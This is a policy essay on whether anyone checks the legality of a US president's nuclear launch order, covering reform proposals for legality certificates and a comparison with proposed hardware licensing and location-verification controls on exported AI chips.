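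His example also shows a gap in the authority check, since a valid code confirms that the order came from the president but not that the Constitution gave the president the power to issue it. The witnesses at the Senate hearing disagreed about the closest real case, starting a war with North Korea. Brian McKeon, a lawyer and former acting under secretary of defense, thought the president would need Congress's approval. Feaver, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, suggested that UN resolutions from the unfinished Korean War might already supply some legal basis.

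The presumption of lawfulness matters most at the bottom of the chain of command, where launch crews have little else to go on. Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command from competent authority. Kehler, who spent much of his early career in missile launch centers, said he had "no way to know" whether the target he was told to strike was legal. He relied on the people above him, and later, as commander, he thought it was his job to settle legal doubts for the crews. McKeon said the system is designed so that a 23-year-old lieutenant does not have to make that decision.

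A match between two codes is also the crews' main evidence that the order is lawful. This is reasonable if somebody higher up has examined the order, but the codes will match even if nobody has, and the crews will still presume that somebody did.

### What a commander would ask

Kehler's two conditions for obeying an order, competent authority and legality, amount to an authority check and a compliance check. He told the senators that as commander he believed he had to judge legality himself. When Senator Ben Cardin asked whether Kehler would disobey a president's order for a nuclear first strike if he thought it disproportionate, even if the White House considered it legal, Kehler said yes.

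In 2025 he told Knight-Boyle that his "initial filter" would have been whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. He would have asked his own operations center, "What's going on here?", and why the president was waking him to talk about nuclear weapons. If the answers showed no good reason to be discussing nuclear use, he said, the officer receiving the order should start by telling the president that the military needs more information, rather than with a flat no.

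These are sensible questions, but they are mainly about policy. "Extreme circumstances" and "vital interests" come from the government's published statements about when it would consider using nuclear weapons. A president could presumably change that policy, and a strike could comply with it but still kill too many civilians. Kehler treats the questions as a starting point for the legal tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality, which someone would still have to apply.

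Nobody at the hearing could say exactly how strict those tests are. Young asked whether an officer should refuse only if no reasonable person could think the order proportionate. McKeon did not know of such a standard, and Kehler said he could not describe the standard off the top of his head.

What would happen after a refusal was even less clear. Kehler said that he would have told the president, "I have a question about this," and "I am not ready to proceed." Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, and Kehler admitted that he did not know exactly. McKeon suggested that the president would probably have the defense secretary order the commander to go ahead. If the commander still resisted, he said, the president would need a new commander or a new secretary, and the country would have "a real constitutional crisis".

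Kehler's successors have made it sound easier. General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said that he would offer the president alternatives to an illegal strike (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). He expected the president to ask what would be legal, and called the process "not that complicated". The Congressional Research Service likewise judged in its *Defense Primer* (2018) that legal doubts were more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. That seems right for a president who wants to act legally. Hyten did not say what he would do if the president repeated the order.

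Weirick and Bracknell (2018), two retired Marine lawyers, argued in *What You Should Know About Trump's Legal Authority* that Hyten had the law wrong. In their view, a general must presume the president's order lawful and carry it out unless it is plainly unlawful, and it would be "inappropriate" even to raise the issue in any other case. They also doubted that Hyten's lawyers in Nebraska would know more international law than the president's lawyers in Washington, and noted that a reply to a nuclear attack would leave no time for a long legal discussion.

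They are probably right about the time, but they go too far in saying that a general should not ask. The Manual's inference protects subordinates who obey an order that later turns out to be unlawful, but it does not mean that a commander whose job includes giving legal and military advice should keep quiet about a doubt. McKeon recalled a senior commander who, in a non-nuclear case, expected a doubtful order and started questioning the Pentagon's lawyers months in advance.

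### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

On three known occasions, people inside the system worried that these checks were not enough. The first was in 1973, when Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that checks prevented one man from launching on a whim. The Air Force took him off missile training and eventually discharged him.

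Hering's question was about the sanity of the president giving the order, which does not determine whether the order is lawful, since even a sane president can order a massacre. Hering also could not have stopped a launch by refusing to turn his key, because the other crews in his squadron had enough votes to launch without him.

His case does suggest that the Air Force did not want launch officers to make this judgment. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes the Air Force's screening for "human reliability" as a way to weed out trainees who asked questions. That is a hostile reading, since the program also exists to keep unstable people away from nuclear weapons. But if the Air Force screens its crews for prompt obedience, it cannot also count on them to catch an unlawful order.

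In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became alarmed by President Nixon's behavior and reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear launch order from Nixon. Knight-Boyle's source is a 2014 *New York Times* obituary of Schlesinger, and she cites no written order.

If the account is accurate, the instruction might have stopped a sudden order from a drunk or desperate president, because a worried officer would have had someone to call. But it could not have stopped Nixon from insisting, because by law the chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the commander "unless otherwise directed by the President". Kissinger was not in the chain. The instruction also added a second person's consent rather than a legal test, so Schlesinger could have blocked a lawful order or approved an unlawful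 one.

General Mark Milley had a weaker position. He was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in January 2021, when a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, and he reviewed the launch procedures with senior officers afterward. *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (Trachtenberg, 2021) repeats the *New York Times* account of the meeting, which came from the book *Peril* by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. In that account, Milley told the officers to follow the procedure no matter who called them, said "I'm part of that procedure", and asked each of them to confirm that they understood. Milley later defended the review before Congress, but the exact wording of what he told the officers comes only from the book.

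Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, objects that the chairman advises the president and may pass on orders but commands nobody. Milley could have made sure that the right people joined the call and had a chance to ask questions. If the president had heard their objections and repeated the order, Milley would have had no authority to stop it. Trachtenberg's remedy for an unfit president is the 25th Amendment, which allows power to be transferred to the vice president, but that seems unlikely to work in the minutes after an order.

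Both Schlesinger and Milley were improvising. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, call a solution that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable" and see constitutional dangers in it. An officer who ignores a president to prevent a catastrophe sets a precedent that a worse officer could use.

### Seven million deaths against 170 million lives

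Weaver gave Knight-Boyle an example of a US nuclear strike that he thinks would be proportionate. It kills 7 million Russian civilians and saves 170 million American civilians, or about 24 lives saved for each life taken. But he said somebody has to demonstrate to the lawyer that the strike will have this effect.

The figure of 170 million is a forecast. It depends on whether Russia would have attacked anyway and on whether the strike would prevent the attack. Suppose, to keep things simple, that any Russian attack would kill 170 million Americans. Let *a* be the chance of an attack if the United States holds back and *b* the chance if it strikes first. Then:

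> Expected American lives saved = 170 million × (*a* − *b*)

The strike saves more lives than it takes only if it lowers the chance of a Russian attack by more than 7/170, or about 4 percentage points. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Chance of Russian attack without a US strike | Chance after a US strike | Expected American lives saved | Russian civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
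| 100% | 0% | 170 million | 7 million |
| 10% | 0% | 17 million | 7 million |
| 10% | 7% | 5.1 million | 7 million |
| 10% | 30% | −34 million | 7 million |

Weaver's example is the top row, where Russia is certain to attack and the strike is certain to prevent the attack. In the bottom row, the strike misses some missiles and provokes Russia into firing them, so it causes 34 million more American deaths on average. The weapons, the targets and the Russian deaths are the same in every row. A lawyer who reviewed the option a year earlier could have estimated the last column but not the first two.

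Even with a perfect forecast, someone would have to compare values. Adding up lives counts a Russian civilian and an American civilian equally, but no legal rule sets their relative weight. Lawyers could also dispute how far the safety of one's own civilians counts as military advantage. Weaver's numbers are so lopsided that most people would give the same answer whatever weights they used, but at 17 million against 7 million, reasonable officers might disagree.

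A favorable sum is also not enough to make a strike lawful. If the 7 million civilians were the target, the attack would fail the test of distinction however many Americans it saved. Some lawyers dispute even this, arguing that a country may answer an enemy's unlawful attack with an otherwise unlawful one, known as a reprisal. Brad Clark, a retired Army lawyer who worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, told Knight-Boyle that the legality of a reprisal "may be in the eye of the beholder".

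To meet Weaver's condition, the planners would need evidence that Russia was about to attack, that they knew where its missiles were, and that the American weapons would destroy them. They would also need to know how Russia's leaders would respond if some of the missiles survived. Satellites can help with the first few, but the planners could only guess at the last, because it depends on what a few frightened people would decide. No court would examine the evidence before the launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the order only has to satisfy officers in the chain of command, who would probably get legal advice but are not lawyers themselves.

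### How far to rely on the officers

Former officials are mostly confident that the military would stop a president who ordered a nuclear strike for no reason. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine senior officers replying, "You got it, boss." He conceded that such a response was theoretically possible but called it "implausible". Feaver argues that the order would be conspicuous because the president would be waking the military, and the many people who have to cooperate would want to know why. If the military had instead warned the president of an incoming attack, everyone would expect a quick decision, and Feaver thinks that the system would carry it out.

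Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, goes further and treats doubts about the officers as an insult to their integrity. He cites senior members of the first Trump administration, such as Defense Secretary James Mattis, who resigned over disagreements with the president. But resigning differs from refusing an order because it leaves the post open for someone more willing. Kurtz's better argument is that news would spread quickly if a president started firing officers until one agreed to launch.

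Senator Ed Markey was not reassured. He told the hearing that the officials who were supposed to resist had "pretty much been hired by the President", and he expected them to think alike. Senator James Risch, defending the president's freedom to act, gave critics further reason to worry by saying that lawyers would not be arguing about proportionality in the heat of battle, because the president would decide, quickly if necessary.

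Little evidence exists to settle this disagreement. Booker asked Kehler for cases from the previous 50 years in which American officers had refused an order they considered unlawful. Kehler knew of no case in which anyone had intentionally given officers such an order, though he knew of many in which lawyers had raised and resolved problems before an order went out. This is a good sign for routine legal review, but it is almost no evidence of what would happen if a president rejected the lawyers' advice. The confident predictions therefore rest mainly on the character and training of officers who have never faced that situation.

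The duty to refuse has also become politically controversial. In November 2025 a group of Democratic lawmakers urged military personnel not to follow illegal orders (Riebling 2025, *Refusing Illegal Military Orders*), and the argument was still going on in the autumn of 2026. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) wrote in *Who Checks the President?* that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public should check contentious policies, not the military. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argued in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. These positions are compatible, since an officer can question an order's legality without claiming a veto over policy. Kehler's check begins with an officer questioning the president, so it would be weaker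 if officers expected to lose their jobs for asking.

Shulkitas (2026) argues in *The Discipline of Refusal* that officers have a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders, which is to refuse them, but no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. The unprovoked first strike that Eatinger describes is difficult for a similar reason, since an officer could not be sure which kind of order it was. The list of approved strikes may also be changing. Cirincione (2026) wrote in *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War* that hawks inside and outside the Pentagon were preparing secret plans that would make nuclear war far more likely. Cirincione is a critic of US nuclear policy, and outsiders cannot check a claim about secret plans.

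The human check is probably weakest during a war. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he says "you don't have much protection against" one who is "erratic in a war". Kehler's first question, why the president is asking about nuclear weapons at all, has an obvious answer once American forces are fighting a nuclear power. The president also has more legal room as commander in chief, and it is easier to claim that a strike will save many lives. An officer who doubted the order would have to challenge the president's forecast of what the enemy was about to do, possibly with missiles already in the air.

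## Proposals to require a certificate of legality before nuclear first use

Today, a commander who doubts a nuclear order must decide alone whether to challenge the president. Several reform proposals would give part of that decision to named civilians, who would have to act before the order reached the launch crews. In some versions, they would issue a certification, a formal statement by a named person that an order meets a rule.

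*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman 2017) sets out the best-known version, which grew out of a study group at Columbia University. The president would still authenticate the order in the usual way. The defense secretary or a designee would then certify that the order is valid, meaning that it came from the president. The attorney general or a designee would certify that it is legal. Neither certificate would be needed under enemy attack.

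The first certificate is another authority check. Betts and Waxman want it partly as a defense against hackers, or an "unhinged" military aide carrying the nuclear football, who might send a false order. They think this is unlikely but worth guarding against. The second certificate would be new, because the president can currently order a strike without any official formally declaring it lawful.

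Betts and Waxman want to address two opposite failures. In one, the president orders a strike rashly and the military obeys. In the other, the president has good reason to strike first, but officers refuse because they doubt that the order is genuine or object to it morally. For example, a commander who thinks the president has been behaving oddly might ignore a sensible order to destroy a nuclear missile that a hostile state is fueling. Betts and Waxman consider this dangerous too, because it would damage civilian control of the military. Their certificates are supposed to help in both cases by giving the commander grounds to wait when they are missing and less reason to hesitate when they are present.

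### Who would decide, and on what question

Under *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, a bill by Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, the defense secretary alone would certify to five congressional leaders that the president's decision to strike first is "valid and legal". The bill defines neither word, and the leaders would have no vote. The secretary could send the certificate up to seven days before the strike or, apparently, minutes before it.

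Senator Markey, the skeptic at the 2017 hearing, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which would prohibit a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. An ordinary authorization of force, like the one Congress passed after September 11, 2001, would not be enough. But the bill would not require Congress to judge whether a particular attack complied with the law of armed conflict.

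*How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019) proposes that two other officials, preferably those next in line for the presidency, must consent to the attack plan the president has chosen. Each would answer only yes or no, and could veto the plan as illegal, as unwise, or because they thought the president mentally unfit.

Jonas and McWhorter (2023), in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, compare these plans and favor requiring the agreement of the vice president and the defense secretary. These two officials would decide only whether to use nuclear weapons, and the president would still choose the size and type of attack. That is a serious weakness if the aim is legality, because agreement to "nuclear use" covers both a strike on a warship far out at sea and a strike on a capital city, which the law treats very differently.

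| Proposal | Who decides | On what question | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general, or designees | Did the president give the order, and is it legal? | First use, except under enemy attack |
| Peters bill | Defense secretary | Is the president's decision "valid and legal"? | First use, except in a declared war, after a nuclear attack, or on warning of a missile |
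| Markey-Lieu bill | Congress | Should the country be at war, and may it use nuclear weapons first? | Any use before two officials confirm a nuclear strike on the US or an ally |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Two officials, preferably next in line for the presidency | Is the attack legal and wise, and is the president fit? | First use and retaliation, with a fallback if officials are out of reach |
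| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defense secretary | Should the US use nuclear weapons? | First use |

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have left committee. On the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, the page *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* still listed the House version of the Markey-Lieu bill in committee in July 2026, and the site listed the Peters bill at the same stage in June. As of March, the last action that BillTrack50, another tracker, had recorded for the Senate version of Markey-Lieu was its referral to committee on the day Markey introduced it. Markey also offered his text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Office of Sen. Ed Markey, 2025). Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

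The war with Iran has made the subject more urgent. On April 7, 2026, President Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called on Congress to intervene. Two days later, another House Democrat cited the war in endorsing the Peters bill (*Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War*). Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that more than 200 groups were still asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack at the end of October. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

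### The president's constitutional powers

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and critics argue that Congress cannot assign part of that role to anyone else. Jonas and McWhorter accept that Congress can declare war and control military funding, but think that choosing the methods of war belongs to the president. The same dispute arose in 1972, when Senator William Fulbright proposed requiring presidents to get Congress's explicit authorization to use nuclear weapons, and colleagues doubted that a statute could impose that requirement.

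An article in Just Security (2022) argues the opposite. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, and Congress already regulates covert action and intelligence surveillance, which are just as secret. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 Supreme Court case on President Truman's seizure of steel mills supports this view. He wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress approves, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress. Congress has so far been silent about who must agree to a launch. If it passed a statute on this, a president who ignored the statute would be acting with the weakest authority, though not necessarily unlawfully.

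Congress's claim to decide on a nuclear first strike depends largely on whether the strike counts as starting a war or as a way of fighting one. An unprovoked strike on a country at peace looks like starting a war, so Congress has a strong claim to decide it. A strike in the middle of a war looks more like a choice of weapon.

Betts and Waxman reply that their certificates would make sure the president's commands are properly carried out. That is a good defense of the validity certificate, but it works less well for the legality certificate, because an attorney general who refused to sign would be blocking a command. A better defense of the legality certificate is that the president has no right to order an unlawful attack.

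The executive branch could avoid the dispute by adopting the rule itself, as Betts and Waxman would prefer. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) suggests that Congress could press it to do so by withholding money for new nuclear weapons. But the Just Security article points out that a president can change or cancel such directives at any time, in secret. So although this version of the rule is the safest constitutionally, it is also the easiest for a reckless president to remove.

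### Delay, and who decides that an attack has begun

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the other side of the world, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes about 15. Blair says that the president may have six minutes or less to decide on a response, so most of the proposals make an exception for responding to an attack. The remaining problem is an attack that seems imminent but has not begun. Blair worries that the Markey-Lieu bill could keep the president from acting if North Korea seemed certain to launch. He also points out that an authorization from Congress could outlast the crisis that prompted it and leave the president free to make a terrible decision later.

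A certificate from one or two officials would take much less time than a vote of Congress, provided the officials could be reached. Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, writes that the defense secretary "will almost certainly be reachable during a crisis". But Blair reports that in exercises and real missile alerts over about a decade, word often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. The Union of Concerned Scientists proposes relying on the system the Federal Emergency Management Agency already uses to track everyone in line for the presidency. If the agency could not quickly reach two of them after a nuclear attack, the president could act with one, or alone.

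The exceptions create a new difficulty because someone has to decide whether they apply. Betts and Waxman do not define "enemy attack". A president who believed, even mistakenly, that one was under way could claim that no certificate was needed, and a false alarm might have the same effect. In the Peters bill, the missile-warning exception applies once early-warning systems detect a missile on course to hit the United States or a listed ally. The bill does not require the missile to be nuclear, or the response to be aimed at the country that fired it. Read literally, it would waive the certificate if a single conventional missile were detected heading for South Korea.

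Under the Markey-Lieu bill, a strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally has taken place. This definition is clearer, and a warning alone would not count as confirmation. But the rule depends on what the two officials tell the president, not on what has happened. If they confirmed an attack that had not happened, the American response would not count as first use and Congress would have no say. If a real attack killed both officials before they could confirm it, retaliation might be illegal until someone took over their posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists largely avoids the problem by applying the same procedure to every use of nuclear weapons.

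### Officials who owe their jobs to the president

The president appoints the defense secretary and the attorney general and can fire them. Jonas and McWhorter think such senior people are less likely to be "yes-men" when faced with something as terrible as nuclear war. That may be true of many of them, but the president needs to find only one who will comply. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official at the Justice Department carried out the order the same evening. Betts and Waxman would let a designee sign, which makes it easier to reach someone in an emergency but possibly also easier to find someone willing to sign.

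The Union of Concerned Scientists prefers the vice president, the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, because the president cannot fire them. Jonas and McWhorter object that involving leaders of Congress would invite partisan deadlock and leaks. Both risks are real, but I expect a speaker from the other party would be a stronger check than anyone in the cabinet. An official the president cannot fire may still agree with the president, however. In April 2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Vice President Vance hinted at using nuclear weapons against Iran.

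Jonas and McWhorter think that the attorney general is too removed from daily military matters to have a veto, and that the Pentagon's own lawyers are better trained to give advice. Blair calls the Betts and Waxman plan one of the strongest proposals, but warns that the legal review could become a "rubber stamp" unless lawyers work out firm guidelines beforehand. He notes that military lawyers have already approved plans with more than 1,500 aim points, many hundreds of them inside cities. An attorney general with a few minutes to decide would probably rely on that earlier approval.

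### What the command center could verify

Betts and Waxman do not describe how the command center would check a certificate. It could presumably treat the attorney general as it treats the president, with a challenge and a secret code. The president's authenticator *s* depends on the message *m* and a secret *k*. Let *c* be the attorney general's authenticator, and *j* the secret behind it. The center's rule would then be:

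> Accept (*m*, *s*, *c*) if *s* = *T*(*k*, *m*) and *c* = *T*(*j*, *m*). Otherwise reject.

The second comparison has the same form as the first. Neither includes whether the order is lawful, *L*(*m*, *w*), because the center does not examine the state of the world, *w*. The attorney general is supposed to have done that, but *c* is the same whether the attorney general studied the intelligence for an hour or signed without reading it. In effect, the certificate adds a second check that the right person signed, and the center still has to take the legality of the strike on trust.

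In the earlier example of an order to strike the site where 30,000 refugees have camped, if the attorney general relies on last year's legal review, the certificate will be genuine but the strike will still be unlawful. Even if the secretary examined the facts carefully before certifying the strike on Monday, the refugees could arrive on Wednesday, and under the Peters bill the certificate would remain valid until the following Monday.

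Engineers could make the signature harder to bypass. According to Blair, the Pentagon's war room and the alternate command centers hold all the codes in a launch order. Their staff could therefore send an order without a certificate, and the crews would not notice. Secret sharing could prevent this by giving the attorney general a necessary part of the weapon's unlock code.

### What a certificate gains

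A certificate would still be a considerable improvement. An official other than the president would have to consider whether the strike was lawful, using current facts if that official insisted on seeing them. How much this second review adds depends on how independent it is of the president's, just as a weapon's two strong links need to be independent of each other. If the president and the attorney general receive the same mistaken briefing, both may approve the same unlawful strike.

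A certificate requirement would also record who judged the order legal. At present, it may be hard to establish afterward who checked an order. An official who had to sign would know that investigators might later ask why. The Peters bill strengthens this accountability by sending the certificate to leaders of both parties, outside the president's control. The prospect of an investigation would deter an official less if they expected a nuclear war to follow.

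The largest gain from a certificate rule is probably legal backing for refusal. A duty officer with no legal training could see that a signature was missing and stop, without having to judge whether the order was plainly illegal. Betts and Waxman expect that the law's mere existence would give subordinates the confidence to resist.

The same mechanism makes refusal harder once the certificate is signed. A commander who thinks an order would cause a massacre would have to contradict the attorney general as well as the president. Some officers who would refuse under the present system might obey. This follows from trying to fix both failures at once, since a certificate that reassures officers about lawful orders will also reassure them about unlawful ones that an official has wrongly approved.

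### A signature and an argument

A signed certificate asks the recipient to trust the signer. An argument that anyone can check does not. Suppose you want to know whether 8,051 is a prime number. A distinguished mathematician could sign a statement that it is not, and you would be sensible to believe it, provided the signature was real and the mathematician was honest and careful. Or the mathematician could write:

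> 8,051 = 83 × 97

You can multiply the two numbers yourself, so it no longer matters who wrote the note, even if it was a liar who forged the signature. Machine-checked proofs extend this idea to much longer arguments.

A legal argument for a nuclear strike could be only partly like this. It might run as follows:

1. The target is a missile base, and the enemy is about to fire its missiles.
2. The missiles would kill at least 2 million people.
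3. The strike would destroy the missiles and kill no more than 400 civilians.
4. Killing 400 civilians is not excessive if it prevents 2 million deaths.
5. Therefore the strike is proportionate.

Anyone can check that the conclusion follows from the first four statements. But the first three are factual claims that need intelligence to support them, and the fourth is a value judgment, so the recipient would still have to trust someone about each. The advantage is that an analyst who knew that the missiles were decoys could dispute the first statement, and a lawyer could dispute the fourth, without either needing to know what the other knows.

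The proposals for certificates do not require anything like this. A one-sentence letter would satisfy the Peters bill. The Just Security article recommends a different kind of statute, the Nuclear Forces Control Act, which would at least state the conditions for nuclear use. It would allow such use only in "extreme circumstances" to defend "vital interests", and only if it was necessary and complied with the law of armed conflict. It would forbid subordinates to take part in a violation, but would not give any of them a formal vote. People could still disagree about whether a given crisis was extreme enough.

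Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the attorney general to attach reasons to the signature. In the refugee case, those reasons might include "The target is an army headquarters, and about 200 civilians live nearby." An officer with that morning's satellite pictures could see that this was false, but would have nothing to compare the pictures with if the certificate held only a signature.

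## AI chips that check who has permission

An attorney general's signature on a nuclear order would show the command center who had approved it. Some controls that researchers have proposed for AI chips work similarly. A chip would run only while it held a signed permission, and it would not check the job its user gave it.

AI companies train and run their systems on specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The problem resembles the one that led to the PAL, because the hardware is in foreign hands and its supplier wants to keep some control over who can use it.

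| Control | Input | Test | Output | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating license | A license, its signature and the chip's identity | Is the signature genuine, does the license name this chip, and is any of it left? | The chip runs, slows down or stops | The issuer has permitted this chip to run |
| Signed firmware | The chip's low-level software and its signature | Did the manufacturer sign this version, and is it current? | The chip loads the software or refuses it | Approved software controls the chip |
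| Location verification | The chip's signed reply to a server, and the time it took | Was the reply fast enough to rule out a forbidden country? | A report to the company or a regulator | A device with the chip's key is within a certain distance of the server |

### Licenses that run out

The operating license is the closest of these to PAL. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew the chip's license key, and the module would block the chip if the license lapsed. The issuer could decline to renew the license if it learned that a front company had bought the chip illegally.

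The nuclear authentication rule described earlier depends on a secret that the sender and receiver share. That would be risky for chips, because a smuggler with a good laboratory might extract the secret from one chip and use it to forge licenses. A public-key signature avoids this danger. The issuer signs with a private key that it never gives out, and the chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Let *q* be the license, *s* its signature, *p* the public key and *V* the checking method. The module's rule might be:

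> Accept (*q*, *s*) if *V*(*p*, *q*, *s*) is true, *q* names this chip, and the chip has not loaded *q* before. Otherwise reject.

The last condition stops a user from loading the same license twice.

In a variant called offline licensing, computation uses up the license. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a meter that counts the chip's operations and slows the chip or turns it off once it has done the licensed amount of work. The chip then needs neither a constant internet connection nor a clock that its owner cannot tamper with. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the issuer wants a license to last 30 days at full speed:

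> 10¹⁵ operations a second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

Someone who stole the chip just after a renewal would get a month of full-speed use, or two months at half speed. Smaller licenses would give a thief less use, but an honest owner would need renewals more often and would lose use of the chip sooner if one didn't arrive. Wiesner accepted the same risk for PALs.

Licensing of this kind is still at an early stage. In its first report, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. By the end of 2024, some firms were selling chips with features that the firms could deactivate remotely, but CNAS found no widely deployed way to stop an unauthorized person from using an exported AI chip. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to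 operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Firmware that only the manufacturer can sign

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. If the firmware carries out part of the license check, a user who can load an altered version can remove the check. A chip with signed firmware checks the signature first and loads only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Similar checks are common elsewhere, and Apple, for example, uses them to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones.

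Old firmware keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a security flaw in it. The CNAS design therefore also requires the firmware to be up to date, so users have to install fixes to keep their chips running. A chip that passes these checks is running the manufacturer's current, unaltered firmware. That firmware may still have undiscovered flaws, and it will run harmful programs as well as harmless ones.

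NVIDIA already offers a related check called attestation, in which a chip reports on its own firmware to a remote verifier. It is part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring GPUs in data centers. As NVIDIA describes it, a program on the server collects measurements that the GPU signs with built-in credentials. NVIDIA's own service compares these with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Attestation works only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The monitoring program can read the machine's settings but cannot change them, so a failed check seems to produce a warning on a dashboard and leave the chip running.

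### Timing a reply

The most promising way to verify a chip's location, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, is to time its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains why the delay is informative: no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance *d* to the chip must satisfy:

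> *d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometers away. A reply after 20 milliseconds would only show that the chip is within 3,000 kilometers, so it could be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't speed up the reply to make it look closer.

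The weak point is the chip's signing key. If a smuggler extracts it, a device in Malaysia can answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. The method recognized the right chip up to 100% of the time, but only in small tests.

Location verification resembles an environmental sensing device more than a PAL, because it tests a physical fact. In a narrow sense, it checks compliance with the rule that a chip must stay out of certain countries. But regulators care about a chip's location mainly because it suggests who is using the chip, and it can be misleading about that. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports findings from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology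 that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot show who is using a chip. Chips in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Shenzhen were renting time on them. The Commerce Department has issued separate rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide.

### From an optional tool to a legal requirement

Location verification has moved fastest. NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it "will require" non-US neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) to use the tool so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips to government auditors. By then, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would begin, and Voltgrid notes that it also gave no total for comparison. The estimate of smuggled chips is more than four times as large as the number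 covered.

Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The timing suggests that NVIDIA shifted because its chief executive was about to face Congress over reports that its best chips had reached China.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by voice vote in March 2026. The main provision of that version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Timed signals would satisfy this, but so could periodic inspections. Rehman objects that inspections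 need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can prepare for them. The worry is reasonable, since CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." He has nothing in writing, but the company's later decision to make its tool mandatory for some customers makes his account more believable.

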